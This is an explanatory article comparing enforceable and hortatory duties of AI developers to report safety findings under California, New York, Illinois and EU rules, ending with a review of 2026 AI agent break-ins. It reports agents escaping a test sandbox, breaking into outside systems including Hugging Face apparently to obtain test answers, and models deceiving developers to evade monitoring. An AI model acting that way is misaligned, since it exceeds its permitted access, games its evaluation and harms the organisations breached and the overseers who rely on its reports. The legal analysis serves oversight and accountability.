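# Enforceable and hortatory duties of AI developers to share safety findings

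## What is a safety finding, and what makes a duty to share it enforceable?

A safety finding is anything a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) learns about the risks or safeguards of its systems. Engineers make such findings when they see a model misbehave in testing, measure how much help it would give a criminal, or work out why a safeguard failed. Developers learn about the dangers of their systems before anyone else, and their findings could help the owner of a server that a model has broken into, a competitor about to train a similar model, or the public agency that would have to deal with an accident. Governments have begun to write duties to share these findings into law.

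In the United States, the sharing of safety findings rested largely on voluntary commitments until September 2025, when California adopted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first enforceable American rules for the most advanced models, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). The European Union (EU) regulates the same companies through its AI Act and a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply with it. These instruments contain some duties that governments could enforce in court and others that are only advice. The two are often worded similarly, so telling them apart takes some care.

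### Five kinds of finding

Suppose a company is testing a coding agent, a model that runs commands on a computer by itself to complete a task. The agent gets into another firm's server and deletes customer records. This is an incident, meaning an event that caused harm or breached a safeguard. If the agent had only obtained the password, and an engineer reading the logs had stopped it before it could log in, it would have been a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not.

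An evaluation result comes from a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or will do when a skilled attacker works on it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, describes a real example. Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. After the model's restricted release in April 2026, the White House briefly explored government review of such models before they reach the public.

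A risk assessment judges how likely and how bad the harm would be, given the test results, the safeguards and the planned use. The company with the coding agent might conclude that the agent could switch off its own monitoring if it worked on the company's internal code, and that the risk is tolerable as long as two people review every change. A research result need not concern any one product. For example, an experiment might show that a common training method teaches models to hide rule-breaking from their monitors.

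Incidents and near misses happen on a particular date, which a law can use to set a reporting deadline. Other findings exist because somebody decided to look for them, so a law that requires sharing them has to tie the deadline to something else. Under SB 53, summaries of risk assessments are due when a large developer releases a new model, and summaries of the risks from its own internal use are due every three months. The categories of findings also overlap. An agent's misbehavior during a test is an evaluation result and perhaps also an incident, and whether the company has to report it can depend on how it is classified.

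### Duties that bind and duties that urge

A duty is enforceable if an outside body can establish and penalise a breach. A hortatory duty urges conduct but either carries no consequence for failing to follow it or is too vague for anyone to show a breach. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, contains both kinds in the same section. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A similar clause encourages developers to report incidents with models too small for the law to cover.

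Both clauses reappear almost word for word in the bill text of Illinois SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the act encourages following best practice. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, has neither clause, but New York lost no enforceable duty by leaving them out.

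A duty can lack a penalty even when the law says "shall" rather than "encouraged", and this is harder to notice. SB 53 requires every frontier developer, meaning every company that trains a model above the law's compute threshold, to report critical safety incidents, a class of events defined in the state laws. Its penalty clause covers only "large" frontier developers, which also exceed a revenue threshold. A smaller company that concealed an incident would therefore break the law, but the act would impose no fine on it. The New York and Illinois texts have the same gap. Other laws might still apply to such a company, but under these acts alone, its duty to report is no more enforceable than if they had said "encouraged".

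### Where the six tests come from

Scholars of international relations faced the same problem in classifying treaties, which range from trade rules with their own tribunals to declarations that nobody meant to apply in court. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes any such rule by three properties. Obligation means the rule legally binds the parties. Precision means it defines unambiguously what they must do. Delegation means third parties have authority to interpret and apply it and to settle disputes.

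Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-depleting substances is binding and precise but delegates little authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Vienna Convention of 1985, the forerunner of the Montreal Protocol, is legally binding, but its substantive commitments are mostly in "general, even hortatory language", so in practice it works as encouragement. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is also imprecise, but Abbott and colleagues rank rules of its type close to the hardest law because strong courts can work out over the years what the words require.

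Soft law can also be a deliberate choice. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, find that states, firms and activists often prefer less precise or less binding arrangements, and that these solve some problems better than hard law does.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave enforcement and compliance out of their definition of legalization, partly because almost no international institution has a coercive sovereign behind it, and partly because including compliance would make it impossible to ask whether legalization improves compliance. Neither reason applies well to a state with an attorney general when the question is what happens to a company that stays silent, so the economics of contracts is more useful here.

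In the textbook contract, a party that breaks its promise pays a penalty high enough that nobody does so. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* explains that real contracts fall short of this because some actions cannot be observed, and others cannot be described and verified to a third party such as a court, even if the people involved know what happened.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) illustrates the problem of description with a power plant next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many potential impurities, so purity is hard to define in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, because high-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce and more expensive for the plant to burn. Both sides can see the ash, but the mine may be within its rights to supply high-ash coal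 because the contract doesn't mention ash. The outcome then depends on who has the right to decide what the contract left open, which Hart calls the residual control right.

California's and New York's laws divide that right differently. Both require a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A California developer can set a different schedule itself by informing the state in writing, while a New York developer must request one and get the state office's agreement.

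An AI regulator is worse off than the power plant, which could at least see the ash, because the regulator may not be able to observe the fact it needs. If three engineers know about a near miss and tell no one, better drafting will not reveal it, though audits, whistleblowers and compulsory records might. A different problem arises if a statute demands reports of "significant" events. Everyone may have watched an event on the news and still be unable to prove that it was significant, and only better drafting can fix that. Investors do so by choosing facts that an accountant can check. Hart cites a study of venture capital deals in which the investor may gain control if earnings before interest and taxes fall below an agreed level.

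Put together, these ideas give six tests for any duty to share a finding.

1. Trigger: what event or fact brings the duty into effect?
2. Content: what exactly must the developer hand over?
3. Recipient: which person or body must get it?
4. Deadline: by when?
5. Provability: could an outsider with legal authority show that the developer failed to do it?
6. Sanction: what does the failure cost?

Trigger, content, recipient and deadline are the parts of precision. Provability combines delegation with verifiability, since someone must have both the authority and the evidence to find a breach. Sanction comes from the textbook contract, and obligation entitles a state to impose one. A duty can pass any of these tests partly or fully. Some tests matter more than others, because a strong court can clarify a vague trigger over time but cannot impose a sanction if the law provides none.

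### One vague clause, rewritten

Almost any corporate policy could include a promise that the developer will share significant safety findings with relevant parties as appropriate. This promise fails all six tests and leaves every open decision to the developer. Two people could disagree about whether a finding is "significant," so there is no clear trigger. "Share" could mean releasing the full logs or writing one line in a blog post. The "relevant parties" might be the company's own insurers. There is no deadline. A developer that told nobody can reply that it judged disclosure inappropriate, and no fact could contradict it. Breaking the promise also has no consequences.

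Making a duty to share safety findings enforceable starts with naming who is bound and using a mandatory verb. The wording "a large frontier developer shall" does both, but it excludes every smaller company, including one whose model is just as dangerous.

Legislators then have to replace "significant safety findings" with something that either happened or did not, such as any event in which one of the developer's models gains access, without permission, to a computer system that belongs to someone else. Most of the loss occurs at this step. The duty no longer covers the near miss with the password, since the agent never got in. It also excludes evaluation results, risk assessments, research results and any type of accident that nobody thought of when drafting, which is the ash problem again. Legislators can and do lengthen the list of events, but only with things they have foreseen.

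The drafter can replace "relevant parties" with a named office. California chose its Office of Emergency Services. Illinois chose both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Naming an office makes it easy to check whether a report arrived, but the duty would no longer cover informing the owner of the server, who arguably needs the news most, or other developers whose agents may have the same flaw.

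A law can replace "as appropriate" with a fixed deadline. New York's gives the developer 72 hours to report from the moment it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That trigger is clever because emails and logs can show what the staff knew, whereas nobody can show when management made up its mind. But the deadline also removes discretion that a developer could use well. A company might have a sound reason to wait until it has closed a security hole, and a report written on the third day may turn out to be wrong.

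An enforceable duty replaces "share" with "file a written report" that gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the model was in internal use at the time. The state reporting forms must include roughly these items. An agency can learn from such a report that something happened, but the report lacks the account of the technical cause that another developer would need to prevent it.

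A breach would still be hard to prove if the only trace of the break-in lay on the developer's own machines. So the clause needs a duty to keep records of what the agents did and to produce them on request. The five-year retention rule in SB 53 is narrower than this and covers only the passages that a developer redacts from its published documents. Even a broad rule misses whatever the company chose not to record. The last addition is a fine that the attorney general can recover in court, and that leaves the victim of the break-in with no claim of its own under the clause. The result might read:

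> A large frontier developer shall report any event in which one of its models gains access to another person's computer system without permission. It shall file a written report with the Office of Emergency Services within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that the event has occurred. The report shall give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. The developer shall keep records of its models' actions on outside systems for five years and produce them on request. For each failure to comply, the Attorney General may recover a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

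A prosecutor could enforce this clause, but it covers only one variety of one of the five kinds of finding, a small part of what the original sentence covered. A legislature could write similar clauses for other events, but it is hard to see how to write one for "an important research result", because experts disagree about which results are important.

### Forms in between

Legislators who want more than that narrow clause can deliver, without falling back on "as appropriate", have a few intermediate forms to choose from.

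One kind is a duty to try, which requires reasonable or adequate effort and leaves someone else to judge whether the effort was enough. The Code of Practice, for example, requires signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. The word "adequate" alone would be nearly useless to an evaluator, but *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the AI testing organisation METR, reports that the Code also recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. An evaluator given three days could cite that figure to argue that its access was inadequate. Whether such a duty becomes more binding depends on whether a court or other body has the authority to interpret and apply it. The EU's competition rules began as imprecise treaty articles and became a detailed body of law only after European courts and the European Commission,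 the EU's executive, had applied them over many years.

Another form is comply or explain, under which a developer may depart from a norm if it says so and gives its reasons. SB 53 applies this to redactions: a developer may cut trade secrets or security details from its published documents, but it must describe the nature of what it cut and justify the cut. The law is weaker on outside evaluators. According to CSIS, a requirement to retain a third-party evaluator was added to the bill in July 2025 but dropped from the final text. Large developers now need only state how far such evaluators were involved, and they don't have to give a reason for using none. Proving that an explanation is missing is much easier than proving that it is a bad one, so comply or explain works best where a company would be embarrassed to write down the true explanation.

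The third is a promise that the company writes and the law makes binding. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, or face a civil penalty. A company whose framework promises to warn other developers of a serious near miss within ten days has created a fairly enforceable duty for itself. If the framework instead promises to warn them "as appropriate", the company has created very little enforceable duty, and SB 53 does not prohibit that wording. New York's requirement is slightly stricter, because frameworks there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

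### The four regimes

The three state laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes them as a de facto national standard. Coverage depends on compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is one tenth of the states' threshold.

| Instrument | Who is covered | In effect | Legal status |
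|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: more than 10^26 operations. Large ones: also more than $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Binding state law |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 | Binding state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Binding state law |
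| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Developers of models with at least 10^25 operations deployed in the EU, unless they obtain a waiver; smaller models by designation | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Binding EU law |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developers that sign, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Same as the Act | Voluntary; one way to comply with the Act |

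New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment that moved it closer to California's SB 53 completed its passage on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's legislative tracker, *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the remaining differences. RAISE exempts universities, has a territorial limit that SB 53 lacks, and requires large developers to register with the state, but it does not include SB 53's whistleblower protections. Registration is due by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In Illinois, the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models.

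It must also be possible to prove that a developer meets the thresholds. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, but compute is harder to prove because the developer keeps the count, which includes later fine-tuning and other material changes as well as the original training run. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, considering whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. Brookings also reports a worry that the thresholds create a regulatory cliff, with companies stopping just short of one of them. It seems unlikely that many firms would turn away revenue to stay under $500 million, but stopping just short of the compute threshold is easier to imagine.

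Federal action could invalidate all three state laws. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and March 2026 White House recommendations that Congress override state laws it considers cumbersome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta has not signed it. But the underlying duties bind signatories and non-signatories alike because they are in the AI Act, though most of the detail is in the Code. Under Article 55 of the Act, a developer that stays outside the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission says it expects such a developer to explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code.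 The regime as a whole therefore works on a comply-or-explain basis. The Commission adds that a developer outside the Code may face more requests for information and model access, because the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, will know less about how the developer complies.

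## Which incidents must developers report, to whom and how fast?

California, New York and Illinois each require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and they define the term identically. They differ in how soon a report is due and in which event the deadline is counted from. The EU's rules cover many more kinds of harm and require far more detailed reports, but the exact deadlines are in the voluntary Code, not the AI Act.

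### What the states count as an incident

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, an event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four descriptions:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized modification or exfiltration of them, "that results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.
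2. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if it leads to someone's death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and it never counts if it happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

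The definitions in *Section 1420* of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and in the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed match California's word for word.

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In California and Illinois, lost equity value isn't property damage, so a stock-market slump set off by a model would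 not count towards the $1 billion.

Except for the clause on deceptive models, every part of the definition requires harm to have already happened. Even the theft of the most capable model's weights would not be a reportable incident until it hurt someone.

The clause on catastrophic risk is less clear about how much harm it requires. Suppose a model attacks a hospital network by itself and causes $200 million of damage, when it could easily have caused $5 billion. One could say that a catastrophic risk materialized, since the potential damage was large enough, or that it didn't, since the actual damage fell short of $1 billion. The second reading seems more natural to me, though only because of how the threshold is worded, and a developer would have every reason to adopt it until a court decided otherwise.

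The coding agent from the earlier example, which broke into another firm's server and deleted customer records, would probably not qualify either. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. If the agent had also falsified its logs to hide the break-in from its developer, the deception clause might apply, but only if the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The deception clause is the only one that can cover an event before anyone gets hurt. It applies only when a model deceives its own developer, so lying to a customer or an outside tester is not enough. It also excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. If engineers set up a scenario to see whether a model will disable its monitoring, and it does, they have no incident to report. If they were testing its hacking skills and it unexpectedly disabled the monitoring, the exclusion, read literally,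 does not apply. The exclusion makes sense, because without it the developers that test most rigorously would file the most incident reports. But developers write their own test plans, and listing deception among the many things a test looks for would make the exclusion easier to claim.

New York's legislature originally defined safety incidents more broadly than California does. According to the National Law Review's summary of the earlier text, the list included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model. None of those entries mentions an injury. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that article and replaced it with one that uses California's definition. New York kept its own deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier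 AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls a marked departure from California's. Developers in New York will have to report sooner than those in California.

### When the state clocks start

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it, but does not define discovery. The 15 days could start when an engineer sees strange log entries, or when the company's lawyers conclude that the entries amount to a critical safety incident. A developer will prefer the later date and can reasonably argue for it, because the law refers to discovering the incident itself, not to learning facts that point to one.

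The reporting section of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from either their determination that it occurred or the reasonable-belief trigger described earlier. The National Law Review advises companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation, and the state will probably take the same view. But because the section joins the two starting points with "or", a developer that was slow to determine that an incident had occurred could argue that it met the deadline by reporting within 72 hours of that determination. Illinois avoids this problem by using reasonable belief alone.

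Suppose an engineer notices signs on 1 March 2027 that a model is falsifying its logs. The safety team confirms it on 12 March, and on 20 March the company's lawyers conclude that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Illinois could argue that the company had grounds for a reasonable belief by 12 March at the latest, which would make the report due on 15 March. The company might claim that the deadline runs from its lawyers' conclusion, which would give it until 23 March in New York and 4 April in California.

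All three states also have a 24-hour duty for incidents that pose an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". In New York and Illinois, this duty has a weaker trigger than the ordinary one because both states return to the word "discovers". The recipient is also less clearly defined. The developer must tell whatever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which might be the police or a public safety agency.

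A more serious flaw is that the 24-hour duty applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. If a model is about to cause its first death and has not deceived its developer, the situation does not yet meet that definition. On a literal reading, the developer then has no duty to warn anyone within 24 hours, even though a warning would do the most good at that point. The duty would apply after the first death if more were likely. Before then, the developer would presumably call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

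The ordinary state report requires only the four items in the rewritten clause earlier, such as the date and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. In California and New York, these items appear only in the instructions for the agency's reporting mechanism. Illinois also includes all but the internal-use item in the developer's own duty, so omitting one of those three is a breach of the act itself.

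None of the three states requires a follow-up report. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report", and so may one that learns its first report was wrong. New York could require one without new legislation, since under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the state office may consider requiring further information after an incident.

The incident section of Illinois's act has no start date of its own, so it takes effect with the act on 1 January 2027. Many of the act's other obligations begin only in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

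### The European deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". They must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The clause, quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm act legal, sets no deadline in days.

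The numbers come from Commitment 9 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A signatory's initial report is due within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, even by the model itself;
- 10 days for a death;
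- 15 days for serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

Developers have more time to report a death than a hacked server. One plausible reason is that an early report is more useful when a failing power grid or a live intrusion can still get worse. It can also take a while to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

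The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. Indirect involvement counts, as does a causal link that the signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood". The Code allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples.

These categories cover much more than the state definition. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine and a patient dies, a signatory has 10 days to report it. In California the same death would probably not be reportable, because nobody lost control of the model, stole its weights or deceived anyone, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The agent's deletion of the customer records would also fall under the 5-day deadline if the breach was "serious".

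The initial report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer must note in the report anything it doesn't yet know. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must submit an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

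By then the developer must also supply a root cause analysis that describes the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other factors that produced those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. The state reports lack this technical account. The final report must also cover any related patterns from monitoring the model after release, which may include data on near misses. A developer could delay the final report by treating the incident as unresolved, but it would then have to keep filing updates.

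Signatories must also look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and by telling users and other companies that build on their models how to report problems. The state laws contain no similar duty to search, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents to report.

The Code requires developers to keep records before an incident occurs. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, explains that the relevant information is often scattered and may be gone by the time a developer learns of an incident. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years from its date or the date of the incident, whichever is later. The same recital states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though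 act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

A developer outside the Code has only the words "without undue delay" and whatever the Commission accepts as an equivalent to go by. If it reports a cyberattack after nine days, the AI Office can cite the Code's five days as a benchmark but would still have to argue that nine days was an undue delay. Article 73 of the AI Act sets another incident-reporting duty, for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's draft guidance on that article (2025) treats it as distinct from the duty on model developers.

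### The incident duties side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Clock | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | Same as California |
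| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief | Date, reasons and short description; the form also covers internal use |
| All three states, urgent cases | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery | Disclosure of the incident |
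| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | Serious incident in one of the four categories | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence, response and recommendations; later, root cause and related patterns |

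### Which words an outsider could prove

A state agency knows whether and when it received a report, so lateness is easy to prove once everyone agrees on when the reporting period began. Most of the difficulty is in deciding when that period began and what counts as an incident.

| Wording | Where it appears | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Death or bodily injury" | State definition | Medical and police records, though the link to a model may be visible only in the developer's logs |
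| More than 50 people or $1 billion | State definition of catastrophic risk | Casualty counts, insurance claims and repair bills |
| "Reasonable belief" | New York and Illinois | Staff messages and logs, which a court can judge by an objective standard |
| Awareness of the model's involvement | EU Code | Staff messages and logs, plus outside warnings that the developer received |
| "Discovers" or "discovering" | California; the 24-hour duty in all three states | Largely the developer's account of when it understood what had happened |
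| "Evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | State definition | The developer's test plans, especially if they carry reliable dates |
| "Imminent" | The 24-hour duty | The developer's forecast at the time |
| "Materially increased" catastrophic risk | State definition | The developer's own risk assessment, unless outside experts get access to the model |

"Materially increased" is probably the weakest wording, and it is in the only clause that applies before anyone gets hurt. The laws give no baseline for measuring the increase. A developer that already rates its model as likely to deceive could say that one more episode didn't increase the risk, while a developer that rates the danger as low could dismiss the episode as a quirk. To prove either of them wrong, an attorney general would need a rival risk assessment from experts who had studied the model and the logs. Even then, the court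 would have to choose between two expert opinions about the probability of a disaster that hadn't happened.

"Imminent" has a similar weakness, though it is easier to judge in hindsight. If someone dies two days after an engineer warned that this would happen, the warning is strong evidence that the danger was imminent. But people outside the company are unlikely to learn that the question had come up when nobody dies.

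A court could give "discovers" a workable meaning by deciding that a company discovers an incident when its responsible staff know the essential facts. That would bring California's rule close to Illinois's. Until a court does so, developers can dispute what the word means.

### What federal law catches

No federal law fills these gaps. CNA reported in a September 2026 explainer that the United States has no broad requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behavior, alarming capabilities or deceptive conduct that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some AI incidents do fall under general laws that were not written for AI.

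Securities rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they judge that investors would consider it material. The company must describe what happened, when, how far it reached and its likely effect on the business. This duty passes several of the six tests, but it exists to protect shareholders and doesn't cover privately held developers. A very large public company might also judge a break-in immaterial even if the same break-in would ruin a small firm.

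Data-breach laws apply when personal information is exposed. All 50 states require companies to notify the people affected by certain breaches, and in some cases regulators too, while federal statutes add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. If the coding agent had copied the customer records, the firm that held them would probably have had to notify its customers. But that firm might not know that an AI model was responsible, and a notice about stolen records need not explain why the model copied them. If the agent had taken only source code, these laws would probably not apply.

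Two federal agencies could act after an incident. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which might include concealing known security weaknesses or making false claims about safeguards. The Justice Department could use fraud, securities and computer-crime statutes, and argue that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime. These powers give developers a reason to be careful about what they claim and what they permit, but they don't create a routine duty to report. A developer that sees alarming behavior in testing may have no clear federal obligation to tell anyone if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

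California and New York allow their agencies to designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own, and a developer can then choose to follow it instead. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois accepts only a federal standard that also requires independent audits. In all three states, the designated standard can be a guidance document, and a developer that opts into it and then fails to meet it violates state law. A state attorney general could therefore enforce federal guidance that carries no penalty of its own, at least against large developers.

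Congress has been slower than the states. Illinois's bill passed the state House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. As of September 2026, federal lawmakers had introduced some proposals and were still considering others, according to CNA. One bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight. As CNA describes it, the bill would require reports at an earlier stage than the states' measures, because an attempt to evade oversight need not succeed or hurt anyone. It would also be harder to enforce, since a failed attempt may leave no trace outside the developer's own systems.

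A separate Senate proposal would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that they were taking precautions. The proposal would not require companies to report incidents, but an official with the power to demand evidence might find the failed attempts that a company had decided not to report.

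## Did the reporting rules catch the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

The reporting rules mostly did not catch the break-ins. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in 2026. A California official said that the best-known break-in, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, fell below that law's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the attack. The public learned of the year's other cases from developers that chose to publish, from a government whose system an agent had entered, and from researchers who found traces of the agents on the open web.

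### Four cases and their dates

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a popular repository of AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

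OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the compromise to 11–13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. It linked the activity to the attack and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then made a public announcement on 21 July. Hugging Face learned who was behind the attack a week after it ended.

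It is less clear when OpenAI first had reason to worry. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, investigated the case with OpenAI's permission, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

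Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and traces the misconfigured tests back to April. KQED warned in its coverage of the Hugging Face attack that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not rule out similar incidents at those companies. Meta disclosed its own breakout within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

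On 18 June an OpenAI agent doing public health research got into an Australian government portal for Medicare and pharmaceutical statistics. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the agent reached non-public files, although the portal holds no individual medical information. OpenAI discovered the break-in during an internal review in August, according to *وكلاء «أوبن إيه آي» حاولوا اختراق مواقع حكومية وجامعية* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, and notified the agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in and at least ten days after discovering it.

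In a near miss at the University of New Mexico on 25 and 26 May, OpenAI agents looking for an archival photograph repeatedly tried to get past the digital library's protections. They failed, and the university found no evidence that systems or data were compromised. The AI research lab Transluce published an account of the episode on 23 September, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG Torrez urges Congress for AI regulation* (2026).

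OpenAI said it had contacted the university. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push* reports that state officials later said neither the university nor the state's justice department had known of the incident until The New York Times wrote about it in September. These accounts are hard to reconcile. A duty to file a dated report with a public office would have made it easy to establish who told whom and when.

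| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim or government | Publication | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July; irregular activity from May | Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | During tests dating back to April | By 30 July | By 30 July, if at all | 30 July | Anthropic |
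| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Services Australia, 10 September | September | Australian government |
| OpenAI agents, University of New Mexico | 25–26 May | By 23 September | Disputed | 23 September | Transluce |

In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* predicted that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce SB 53. Newspapers and outside researchers did much of the work of uncovering the break-ins, but the developers' own disclosures mattered more than that forecast implied.

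### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

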